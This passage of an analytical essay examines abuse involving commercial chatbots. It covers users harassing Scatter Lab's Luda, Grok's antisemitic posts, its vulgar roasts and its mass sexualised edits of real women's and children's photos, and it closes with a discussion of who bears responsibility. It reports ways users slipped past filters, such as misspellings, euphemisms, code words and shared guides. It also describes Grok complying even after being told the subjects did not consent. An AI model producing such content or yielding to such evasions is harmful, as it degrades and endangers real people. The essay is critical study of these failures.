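The simplest reply to Lee Jae-woong is that users choose to harass. Nobody had to send Luda a sexual insult, and press reports do not suggest that most users did. The men on Arca.live had to find the guides, read them and try them out. The female character did not force anyone to harass, but it may still have affected how many people chose to. Retailers keep spirits behind the counter to reduce theft, even though shoplifters also choose to steal.

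Brahnam and De Angeli (2012), in *Gender Affordances of Conversational Agents*, compared what people wrote to chatbots presented as male and as female. Those presented as female more often received sexual attention and swearing. This is some evidence against Kim's claim that the chatbot's gender makes no big difference. The chatbots in that study were much simpler than Luda, and users in South Korea in 2021 may have behaved differently, but the finding supports the view that a female character invites sexual abuse in the sense defined above.

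Scatter Lab later introduced a second character, Kang Da-on, whom Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI* describes as a 25-year-old male art student with an attentive manner. The company could test Kim's claim directly among its own users by counting the sexual and insulting messages that each character received, provided that it accounted for differences between the people who chose to talk to each.

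Making a chatbot seem human may also change whom people blame. *The role of perceived freewill in crises of human-AI interaction* describes an experiment in which people who read about a more human-like AI held the AI more responsible for its unethical behaviour and its developer less responsible. If that holds generally, a company that gives its chatbot a charming personality would be blamed less when the chatbot misbehaves. Kim's comparison with a child would then have helped the company, whether or not he intended that.

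### Voice assistants that took insults meekly

Companies had presented software as female before Luda. Apple's Siri and Microsoft's Cortana typically spoke by default in the voice of a friendly young woman, which Oh connects with the stereotype of the female secretary. UNESCO's 2019 report on the subject takes its title, *I'd Blush If I Could*, from a reply Siri gave to a user who called it a "bitch". When someone asked Siri whether it was a feminist, it said it didn't really know. Internal documents leaked in 2018 showed that Apple had told Siri's writers to deflect such questions or not engage with them.

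UNESCO objects to both the assistant's voice and its replies. A female voice that carries out orders all day may fit an old idea that women exist to serve. A bashful reply goes further by responding to an insult as if it were flirtation, and UNESCO argues that such replies make the assistant seem tolerant of sexual harassment or even welcoming to it. The reply invites abuse more clearly than the voice does. Many people can hear a woman's voice read out a recipe without wanting to insult it, but a coy joke in response to an insult gives the user a reason to try another.

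Apple may well have only wanted to avoid arguing with a customer. *#MeToo Alexa* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2018) collected many systems' replies to sexual harassment and found that commercial assistants mainly avoided answering. Avoidance obviously appeals to a company whose assistant people use at home. It permits the abuse but does little to reward it, and is much better than Siri's reply about blushing.

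### How much abuse chatbots receive

Long before Luda, researchers had noticed that people readily insult chatbots. De Angeli and Brahnam's *I Hate You!* (2008) analysed spontaneous conversations with Jabberwacky, a general conversation chatbot, and found that they often brought out sexual and abusive language. The ConvAbuse dataset, published by Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser in 2021, gathered real messages to three systems: a social chatbot, a rule-based one and one that helped with tasks. It contained more sexual aggression than the usual collections of online abuse, and this aggression was directed at the character that the system presented.

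Dinan and colleagues cite an estimate that 5% to 30% of what users say is abusive. Much of that range must come from differences in the systems, the users and the definition of abuse. People have less occasion to make sexual remarks to a program that books train tickets than to a chatbot that asks about their day, and a researcher who counts every swear word will find more abuse than one who counts only insults to the chatbot.

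In a small study, *Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined what Luda users chose to show one another. They collected 639 posts, written between 1 and 8 January 2021, from a Luda forum on DC Inside, a large Korean discussion site. Each post combined a screenshot of a chat with a title. Three researchers judged what users revealed about themselves in the chat and whether the title matched how they had behaved in it.

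In 12.7% of the posts, users expressed negative feelings or opinions, a category that included insults and sarcasm aimed at Luda but also bad moods unrelated to it. Positive feelings were nearly twice as common, at 23.5%. Some users wrote that they had found a friend in Luda and felt understood in a way they did not with other people. In just over half of the posts, users revealed nothing about themselves.

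Another 16.3% of the posts were "double-faced", meaning that the user was friendly to Luda in the chat and then mocked it in the post's title. The researchers agreed only moderately about which posts fit this category (0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Some of these users revealed nothing about themselves and asked malicious questions about sexism and other social issues, apparently to get an answer worth posting.

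These figures don't measure how common harassment was, because the forum was for fans, users chose which screenshots to post, and the researchers stopped collecting just before the scandal brought in many newcomers. The guides on Arca.live were on a different site. The study does establish that people wanted very different things from Luda, and that a polite chat could be the setup for a joke mocking it.

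A second paper on the same posts, Cho, Kim and colleagues' *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (2022), found that users devised creative ways to test Luda's limits without being penalized, and that the words of a chat did not always reveal what the user was testing. In *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform*, Song, Hong and colleagues studied more than six million pairs of messages from SimSimi, another commercial chatbot, and pointed to deliberate misspelling as a common way to get past filters. A count of abuse based on a list of bad words will therefore be too low, especially for the most determined users.

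### The penalty, the checklist and the relaunch

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission began investigating Scatter Lab on 12 January 2021, the day after the suspension. On 28 April it imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, then about US$92,900. This was a surcharge of 55.5 million won plus a fine of 47.8 million, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). Oh's figure of 133 million won appears to be a mistake. The penalties came to roughly 170 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 people whose messages the company had used.

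The commission found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act, and Future of Privacy Forum describes the main ones. Users of the older apps had accepted terms that mentioned "New Service Development" when they logged in, but the commission held that they could not have known from this phrase that their private messages would be used in a chatbot. Scatter Lab had not deleted or encrypted names, phone numbers and addresses in the training data. It had posted 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, revealing 22 first names and 34 locations. It had also collected the personal information of more than 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent.

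Scatter Lab would have owed the same fine even if neither Luda nor its users had been abusive, so the fine does not prove that the developer was to blame for the hate speech. The people whose messages the company used also sued. In June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court awarded them up to 400,000 won each, rejecting the company's arguments that it had disguised the data sufficiently and that training a chatbot counted as scientific research. Scatter Lab appealed, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

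Scatter Lab addressed the abuse in an AI Chatbot Ethics Checklist, which it developed with a state research institute, academics, lawyers and civic groups. Kim presented the final draft at a government forum in August 2022, which Cha covered in *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'... AI Companies and Government Gather to Discuss*. The checklist is organised around the ten requirements of South Korea's national AI guidelines, which include privacy, respect for diversity, accountability and safety. The science ministry planned to draw on it for model checklists that other companies could use.

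Oh read the Korean text line by line and found one sentence about the sexual harassment, in which the company says it has "seriously considered" the issue and is continuing to think about it. In the rest, the company treats Luda's failures as engineering problems with engineering solutions and never discusses whether the character should have been different. Oh also finds it inconsistent that the document opens with affectionate messages from users and calls Luda their "precious friend", then discusses it as a technical system that needs better filtering. A company that wants users to feel they are talking to a friend has some reason to think about how they will treat the chatbot.

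Scatter Lab changed much of the engineering for Luda 2.0, released on 27 October 2022, but kept the persona of a lively female student. The new version composed its own replies, so it could no longer send users a sentence that a real woman had once typed to her boyfriend. The company trained it on new data without specific information about gender or age. A separate model checked users' messages for sexual content, aggression and bias, and when it found any, Luda changed the subject or gave a prepared answer. For example, it might reply "Isn't that a prejudice?" to an attack on a minority. The company also introduced penalties for abusive users.

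In a test that October, Scatter Lab classed 99.56% of a random sample of Luda's replies as safe, against a target of 99%, according to Seungjin Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*. This is the company's own figure, and it depends on what the company counted as safe. The first Luda exchanged some 80 million messages with users within days of opening. At that rate, 80 million replies would include about 350,000 unsafe ones.

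### Characters that abuse their users

Scatter Lab's next success was Zeta, launched in 2024, which lets users design characters and act out stories with them. In some of these stories, the chatbot abuses the user rather than the reverse. One of the most popular characters is Su-hyeon, an attractive school bully who swears at the user and humiliates them. Moon (2025), in *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens*, reported that Zeta had around 900,000 monthly users, who spent an average of 2 hours and 46 minutes a day on it. Some 87% were in their teens or twenties, and 65% were female.

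People who choose Su-hyeon know what to expect. They resemble the user who asks ChatGPT for a roast, and the story has no victim outside the conversation. But Zeta's design does more than permit the abuse, because it recommends trending characters. Zeta also often shows users two possible replies, asks them to pick one and retrains the model on their choices. Jung Ji-su, who leads the product, said that what matters is whether a reply feels emotionally engaging. If users tend to pick the crueller or more suggestive reply, the retraining will push the model that way for everyone, including those who wanted a milder story.

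Moon's newspaper also found it easy to steer Ha-rin, a shy transfer student, into exchanges that were obviously sexual in undertone but never explicit. Zeta bans users under 14 and applies what it calls a 15+ standard, but no outside body rates it. Ha Joo-young, the company's lawyer, admitted that the filters were not perfect and said no system could be with 2.3 billion conversations a month. Kim had said much the same about Luda's keywords four years earlier. The bully is one of Zeta's attractions, and knowing that a filter will fail is a reason to look harder at what the rest of the product encourages.

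### What is wrong with abusing a chatbot

Members of Arca.live argued about this during the Luda affair. Some said that a chatbot is an algorithm without a life of its own, so the rules that protect people cannot apply to it. Others thought that if chatbots have some intelligence, people owe them the same dignity they owe humans. Both sides assumed that the answer depends on what Luda was. If that were so, the first side would have a much stronger case, since nothing suggests that a program choosing from a list of old text messages could mind what anyone said to it.

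But a person's treatment of a chatbot can be wrong even if it does not wrong the chatbot. A Korean AI association took this view at the time. Asia Economy's *'Iruda' Engulfed in Discrimination and Hate Controversy* reported the association as saying that sexual harassment of Luda might not be a legal problem but was certainly an ethical one.

Other people often do see the abuse that users type to a chatbot. Users publicly posted guides to making Luda a "sex slave" and shared screenshots to show off. A young woman who came across these posts would learn how some men talk about a woman her age when they expect no consequences. Their contempt is meant for women like her, or at least applies to them. However, this objection applies only to posting the abuse, not to typing the same things in private.

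Luda's replies were messages that real women had written, mostly to people they trusted, without knowing that Scatter Lab would use them this way. The man who coaxed a sexual reply out of Luda may have been reading a stranger's intimate message. He probably didn't know that, so the wrong is mainly Scatter Lab's, but it is odd to say that the conversation involved no woman.

In November 2025, a South Korean appeal court upheld damages of 100,000 won for each of the five performers who appear as the animated pop group PLAVE, after a user posted insults about the group's virtual members. Kang (2025), in *Appeals Court Upholds Ruling in PLAVE Trolling Case*, summed up the principle as insulting the person by insulting the persona. That principle would not have covered insults to Luda, because no performer was behind the character.

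The remaining case is the man who abuses a chatbot in private, with no borrowed messages and no audience. Some people would say that enjoying the humiliation of a pretend woman reveals a bad character even if it never hurts anyone, and perhaps it does. But few of us think worse of people who enjoy pretend murders on television. To explain why this pretence is worse, we have to say something about how it affects the person who engages in it.

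### Whether the habit carries over to people

Immanuel Kant gave the classic form of this argument, about animals, in his lectures on ethics. He thought that people had no direct duties to a dog, but that a man who is cruel to his dog becomes hard in his dealings with people too. The worry is more specific with a chatbot that talks like a young woman, because the user practises sentences he might say to a real woman and nothing unpleasant happens to him when he says them.

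It is also possible that abusing a chatbot does not make people treat women worse. Most people know that they are typing to software, and may keep chatbots and people apart as easily as players of violent games separate the game from real life. A few might work off their hostility on the chatbot and have less left for their colleagues. The studies of abuse aimed at chatbots do not show which prediction is right, because the ConvAbuse messages and the Luda screenshots record what people typed but not how the same people behaved towards women before or afterwards.

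Even a study that did have this information could be misleading. If it found that men who insult female chatbots are also ruder to women at work, those men might have been rude before they used the chatbots. To test whether the chatbots contributed, researchers would have to randomly assign people to chatbots that tolerate abuse or chatbots that do not, then measure how they treat real people some months later, preferably without relying on self-reports.

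In the double-faced posts in the study by Cho and colleagues, users described being nice to Luda and were then nasty about it for the benefit of other forum members. If much of the harassment was a performance of this kind, users may have been picking up a habit that had less to do with Luda than with one another, and the forum would be the place to look for its effects.

The worry is most serious for teenagers, who made up most of Luda's users and are still learning how to treat people they find attractive. Lee Chang-ho of the National Youth Policy Institute told Moon, in a discussion of Zeta, that acting out an erotic or violent scene is more intense than watching one, and that teenagers "cannot tell where the algorithm ends and their own feelings begin". His institute surveyed nearly 6,000 pupils in early 2024, but the survey covered how they used AI, which was mostly for homework and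 for about half an hour a day. His view of how role-play affects teenagers is informed and plausible, but nobody in the Luda or Zeta affairs has tested it yet.

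## Grok: insults and sexualised images made on request

Users of Grok have mostly just typed what they wanted, whereas the men who wanted sexual replies from Luda had to find out which words Scatter Lab had blocked and think of euphemisms for them. Grok's developer, xAI, also owns X, the social network formerly called Twitter. When users tag Grok in a post on X, it replies in public from its own account, so xAI is the chatbot's developer and operator and also the publisher of its replies.

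### What users asked in July 2025

On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok. Over the weekend, the company added a line to the system prompt telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

On the Sunday, a user asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and put subversive themes into films. Grok answered "Jewish executives", as WIRED's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025) reported. The question strongly hinted at that answer, but it was open-ended and did not try to trick Grok.

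Grok's output got much worse on Tuesday 8 July, after a user asked it who a woman in a screenshot was. Grok named her as Cindy Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and commented on her surname with a phrase that neo-Nazis use about Jews. The accusation was false. NPR found what seemed to be the video shown in the screenshot online from 2021, four years before the floods. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, traced the name to a troll account on X that had posted about the dead children. A troll had therefore supplied some of the material, but the user who asked about the screenshot may only have wanted a name.

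Other prompts were less innocent. One user asked which historical figure of the 20th century would be best suited to "deal with this problem", and Grok recommended Hitler. When someone asked why Hitler would be effective, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, NPR reported, and other users got it to write violent stories of rape. Some of the stories were about Will Stancil, a political analyst, and included instructions for getting through his front door, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025).

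Some posts had no obvious prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* mentions antisemitic comments in threads where nobody had clearly asked for them, and Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* found that Grok had begun to bring up Cindy Steinberg unprompted. Members of Congress wrote in a letter to Musk, published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2025), that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

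### What each explanation covers

Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". Late that Friday the company apologised and published a longer account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quoted at length.

xAI (2025) attributed the posts to a change it had made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The change was to the code that prepares posts for the model, not the model itself, and it accidentally added discarded instructions to what the model received. Staff experimented with the instructions and identified three that had caused the posts. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded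 that these lines had led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. Chatbots commonly agree with hostile speakers, and here the developer's instructions encouraged it. xAI switched Grok off on X 16 hours after the change, citing "increased abusive usage".

Musk's remark fits the neo-Nazis and the people who asked for rape stories, since they wanted abuse and Grok complied. It fits the question about historical figures reasonably well, but not the user who asked about a screenshot or the posts that nobody requested.

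"Manipulated" is also a doubtful word for most of these exchanges. The users in the press reports generally did not try to hide what they wanted, and most of the goading looks more like a series of plain requests. On the evening of 8 July, the Grok account announced that xAI had taken action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". If xAI had to add that check after these exchanges, there was probably no effective one for users to defeat beforehand.

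xAI's explanation covers more of what happened on 8 July, including hateful replies to people who had said nothing hateful themselves but had joined a thread in which others had. It cannot cover the reply about Hollywood, which came a day before the faulty change. The line about politically incorrect claims is a likelier cause of that reply, if xAI had already added it when the user asked. The company removed this line on the Tuesday but did not mention it in its account.

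Instructions also don't explain where the antisemitic tropes came from. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data. He said the new instructions seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic material from that data.

The two explanations are compatible, and Musk later combined them. PC Gamer reported that he blamed a "system prompt regression" that had allowed people to manipulate Grok. On this view, users largely determined the subject of the abuse, and xAI's instructions led Grok to produce it when asked.

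The July incident was at least the third time in 2025 that xAI had blamed a change to Grok's instructions for embarrassing behaviour. In February, users found that someone had told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and an xAI engineer blamed a colleague who had made the change without approval. In May, Grok answered questions on unrelated subjects, such as a baseball player's pay, by talking about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Czopek, the company called this an "unauthorized modification" and promised that employees could no longer alter the prompt without review. In July, either the faulty change escaped review or the reviewers missed its effect. xAI says it tests Grok before releasing changes, using the kinds of people who post on X. The members of Congress wanted to know whether those tests included checks for antisemitism.

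### Vulgar comments and "roasts" in 2026

Grok kept producing abusive text after the July fixes. In early March 2026, X users began asking it for uninhibited, "vulgar" comments. Harris (2026) reported in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* that a Sky News analysis had found profane and racist replies about Islam and Hinduism. The British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible".

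At about the same time, users were challenging Grok to "roast" people. On 10 March an anonymous user asked it to roast Karin Keller-Sutter, Switzerland's finance minister, and it produced a stream of sexist and vulgar remarks about her, according to The Next Web's *A former Swiss president just filed criminal charges over AI-generated abuse* (2026). Swiss press reports collected by the AI Incident Database add that the user had specifically asked for vulgarity and sexism. Unlike the people who ask ChatGPT to roast them, Keller-Sutter had not asked to be roasted. She filed a criminal complaint ten days later.

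In the March episodes, users asked Grok for vulgar abuse of people and religions, and Grok wrote and published it. No faulty update seems to have been involved. The check on hate speech that xAI had announced the previous July either did not cover such requests or did not work on them.

### The image-editing feature

Before Grok edited pictures on X, xAI had a separate app called Grok Imagine that generated images and videos. In August 2025, fifteen groups led by the Consumer Federation of America asked US authorities to investigate it. At that time, the app had some barriers to using photographs of real people, according to the federation's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026).

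xAI then added a feature that let users alter pictures on X itself. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* dates the launch to 29 December. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains how this made sexualised fakes of real women easier to make and publish. Someone who wanted one used to need a special tool, a photograph to upload, a private place to generate the picture and another website to publish it on. On X, the photograph was often already in the woman's own post, and Grok published the altered version as its reply.

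Use of the feature took off on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. The picture was a joke at his own expense, but it also advertised what the feature could do. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that the Grok account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million from then until 8 January, about 14 times as many.

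Users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Some of the women were well-known actresses or musicians, while others seemed to be ordinary X users. One of them told Grok on 5 January to delete a picture of her, adding, "I didn't give you my permission". The news site Indicator reported that Grok also put a bikini on the body of a woman whom an immigration officer had just killed in Minneapolis.

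The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X* reported that a researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors. Users also coached one another on prompts, but much of this advice, unlike the guides for Luda, was about improving pictures that Grok would already make.

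### How many images there were

Several groups estimated how many sexualised images Grok had posted. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh examined the images Grok posted over 24 hours in early January and counted about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one that detected women and another that classified images as sexual or not. They then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the images were sexualised pictures of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million posted by 8 January.

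The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, classed 12,995 images in a random sample of 20,000 Grok images as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center estimated that Grok had made about 4.6 million images in the period. Scaling the sample up to that total gave roughly three million sexualised images, including an estimated 23,338 that appeared to show children.

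| Estimate | Period | Images included | Total | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" | about 160,000 | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised, showing women | 1.8 million | about 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | about 11 days from 29 December | Sexualised, showing anyone | 3 million | about 11,400 |

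The estimates differ partly because they cover different days and define the images differently. The Center counted images of anyone in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Its definition does not require the person to be real or to have objected. Its total of three million would therefore include a picture a woman requested of herself in a swimsuit, or one of a swimsuit model who does not exist, so it does not measure how many times Grok abused somebody.

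The figure for children, 23,338, has a further weakness because it rests on only 101 images. Allowing for chance in the sample, it would be better to give a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and even the low end is terrible. That range still assumes that the Center judged ages correctly, which is hard to do from a picture.

Conger and colleagues used their own method and a narrower definition than the Center, and still found well over a million images. Readers might otherwise suspect the Center of wanting a large total, because Musk had sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. Of these people, 81% appeared to be women. It seems safe to conclude that Grok was posting thousands of sexualised images an hour, whichever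 estimate is closest.

### What the company said and changed

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January the Grok account had conceded "lapses in safeguards" in a post. The chatbot generates most of the account's posts, but xAI staff have also used the account for announcements, so it is hard to know whether this was an admission by the company.

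In early January, Musk posted that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". xAI later quoted the post at the top of its lawsuit against a user, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. The warning was aimed at users and covered only illegal material. Many of the bikini pictures were probably legal in many of the places where users requested them, so the warning did not apply to them there.

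On 8 January X restricted image generation by the Grok account to users who paid for premium features, and the number of images fell sharply. According to the Associated Press (2026), the company said that limiting the tools to paid accounts would improve accountability. Presumably this is because it knows more about users who pay. But subscribers could still ask for the same pictures. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit in which Lefkowitz argued that the paywall made money from the feature without dealing with the risk.

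About a week later, the company addressed the requests themselves, announcing that nobody would be able to use the Grok account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new limits also did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual images in private. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, had linked the app to sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator.

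South West Londoner reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample, or about 29 of 101, were still on X on 15 January. Grok had already posted these images, and X could have removed them without a new safeguard.

### Reuters' tests and the rival chatbots

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes how nine Reuters reporters in Britain and the United States then tested Grok on photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, and told Grok that the people in the photographs were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed to this.

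In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the person pictured was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. One reporter told Grok that a colleague was ashamed of his body because he had been abused as a child, and Grok kept making images even after the reporter said the colleague had seen them and was crying.

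In the second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts. The rate had fallen from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts this could be chance, and Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything. When Grok did not comply, only seven of its responses described the request as inappropriate. In other cases it returned an error message, did not answer, or made a picture of somebody else.

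The reporters openly stated in their requests what the harm would be and who would suffer it, so a system able to refuse on that basis could have done so. The tests had no real victims because the reporters had agreed to take part, but the only information Grok received was the story in their requests.

Reuters also gave identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every time, usually with a warning about consent. This is good evidence that a developer could make a chatbot refuse such requests in January 2026. However, open requests are easier to refuse than disguised ones, which the reporters did not try on Grok's rivals. They also did not ask any of the chatbots for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

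### Grok in February and March 2026

A month later, Fontana and colleagues measured how often Grok was still producing sexualised images of real people on request. X had turned down their application for research access, so they used ten of their own accounts to sample Grok's public replies between 19 February and 27 March. Of about two million conversations, 50,041 contained an image from Grok that they could analyse. An AI model picked out 2,643 in which a user seemed to have explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, which is 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations. Leaving out 57 cases in which users said they were the person in the picture lowers the figure to 2.94%.

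This 3% is not comparable with the Center's 65%, so the two figures do not show that the restrictions removed nearly all the abuse. The Center counted every image of someone in revealing clothes, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only confirmed requests about real people. They have no figures from before the restrictions and say that they cannot tell whether the rate rose or fell. They do show that users could still get such images almost every day, two months after X said that it had stopped them. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) also reported that Grok was still producing them. By then, the company faced court cases in several countries.

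The requests came from 839 users. Most users appeared in the sample only once, but the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. About 81% of the targets looked like women. The researchers classed 22.7% as private individuals, though the model they used to sort people by public role was right only about half the time. Most requests were for edits to clothing, including many that were openly for less clothing.

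After X tried to prevent these images, some users began to manipulate Grok. Lefkowitz's audit of 43 incidents found people using substitute terms to get past the safeguards. A man who asked Grok on 5 January to put a colleague in a bikini was making a plain request, but if he used a code word in February to get the same picture, he was manipulating Grok.

### The safety team and the system prompt

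Much less is known about why xAI released the editing feature as it did. After buying Twitter, Musk cut much of its trust and safety staff, as NPR recalled, along with an advisory group. The loss of people who might have objected is one possible explanation, but they moderated what users posted on Twitter, and most of the cuts came before Grok existed. Although the cuts may have left X slower to remove images, they do not show who at xAI reviewed the editing feature or whether anyone warned against it.

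The public can read the system prompt instructions for the antisemitic posts of July 2025, and xAI has said which ones it blames. It has given no comparable account of the sexualised images. X and xAI did not respond to the New York Times, and xAI repeatedly answered Reuters with the words "Legacy Media Lies". Outsiders can therefore see that Grok complied with requests for the images, but not whether xAI had told it to comply, had left out an instruction to refuse, or had written one that failed.

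The two state attorneys general who sued in November 2026 make the most serious allegation, that the company built a "spicy mode" into Grok to produce nudity. Part of this has some support, because the Consumer Federation of America quoted an xAI employee as saying in 2025 that Grok Imagine could "do nudity", so the company knew this and was willing to say so. But that remark was about a separate app, and a company that wants its product to draw naked people may not want it to undress a real woman who has posted a holiday photograph. The courts have yet to test whether xAI intended that or did not take enough trouble to prevent it.

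## What it means to be responsible for a chatbot's output

In early January 2026, X's safety account blamed users for the sexual images of children they had asked Grok to make. It did not apologise for how Grok worked, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). The state attorneys general who sued over Grok's images in November blamed the company. Some news outlets had reported that Grok itself had apologised. These answers conflict less than they seem to, because "responsible" has several meanings and people seldom say which one they mean.

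### Five meanings of "responsible"

In 1967 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated four meanings of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain who lost his ship. As captain, he was responsible for his passengers' safety because looking after them was his job. He said storms were responsible for the wreck, meaning they had caused it. Doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning he was sane enough to control them. The courts held him responsible, so he had to take his punishment and pay. *Hart on Responsibility* calls these role, causal, capacity and liability responsibility.

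Arguments about chatbots need a slightly different list of responsibilities: a party may have caused the output, be to blame for it, have to explain and answer for it, have a duty to prevent similar output, or owe compensation. Hart's liability responsibility covers both blame and compensation, but it helps to separate them because people can owe compensation without having done anything wrong. The duty to prevent similar output resembles the captain's duty to his passengers. The duty to explain comes from Gardner's *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (2008). Gardner thinks that philosophers have concentrated too much on blame, and that responsibility is most basically the ability to answer for oneself by giving a justification or an excuse.

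Suppose a garden centre has a chatbot on its website to answer questions about plants. The chatbot runs on a model from an outside developer. Joan, a cashier, refuses to give a customer, Colin, a refund. He asks the chatbot to describe her in the style of a plant label and make her sound old and ugly, and it does. Colin posts the label as a review of the garden centre, and Joan is so upset that she misses two days' work without pay.

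If "responsible" means causing the label, the chatbot is arguably the most responsible, since it generated the words. Colin, the garden centre and the developer also caused it, because the label would not exist without each of them.

Colin is the most to blame. He set out to humiliate Joan, whereas the two companies at worst failed to stop him.

The garden centre has to answer to Joan before anyone else does. She works there and can fairly ask her manager why the shop's own website helps customers insult the staff. The manager may need to get part of the answer from the developer, but still has to give Joan an answer.

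The developer has the strongest duty to prevent the next label. Colin can promise to behave and the garden centre can restrict its own chatbot, but only the developer can train the model to refuse such requests in every shop that uses it. The developer would have this duty even if it had done nothing wrong and nobody had made such a request before.

Colin owes Joan her lost pay, because he caused the loss by mistreating her. But suppose the garden centre promises in its staff contract to make up any wages lost through abuse by customers. Joan can then claim the money from her employer straight away, and her employer can try to recover it from Colin.

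Companies have also answered questions about blame when the public was asking about prevention. Musk's warning to people who made illegal content with Grok may have been fair about blame, but it didn't help a woman who wanted to know who would prevent the next picture. Microsoft's Peter Lee responded better after Tay, blaming the attackers without excusing his company.

### Control and knowledge

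According to Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, the idea at the core of Hart's work goes back at least to Aristotle and holds that people are answerable for their actions only if they can understand the considerations that bear on them and can direct their own behaviour. For a particular event, this gives the two usual conditions for blame, which are that the person had enough control over what happened and that they knew or should have known what they were doing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning does not meet the first condition, and a host who serves nuts to a guest who has hidden an allergy does not meet the second.

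Colin meets both conditions. Nobody made him ask for the label, and he knew what it was for. He did not control the exact wording, so he would not be to blame if the chatbot had added a racial slur he had not asked for. If he then posted it, he would be to blame for that, because he would already have read it.

Users who manipulate a chatbot usually meet the conditions even more clearly than Colin does. Getting round a safeguard takes some effort, and they know from the safeguard that the developer objects. At the other extreme, the person who asked Tay whether Ricky Gervais was an atheist chose the question but could hardly have expected an answer about Hitler.

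A developer can retrain or withdraw its chatbot, but it does not choose each reply. Its knowledge is limited in a similar way. The garden centre's supplier presumably knew that some customers would ask for insults, but it had never heard of Joan. Whether such general knowledge is enough to blame a developer depends on what counts as foreseeable misuse.

Ignorance and loss of control do not always excuse people. Hart's captain may have been too drunk to steer, but he is still responsible because he was sober when he started drinking. Likewise, a developer that releases a chatbot without testing it cannot defend itself by saying it did not know what tests would have shown.

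### Why blaming the user more need not excuse the developer

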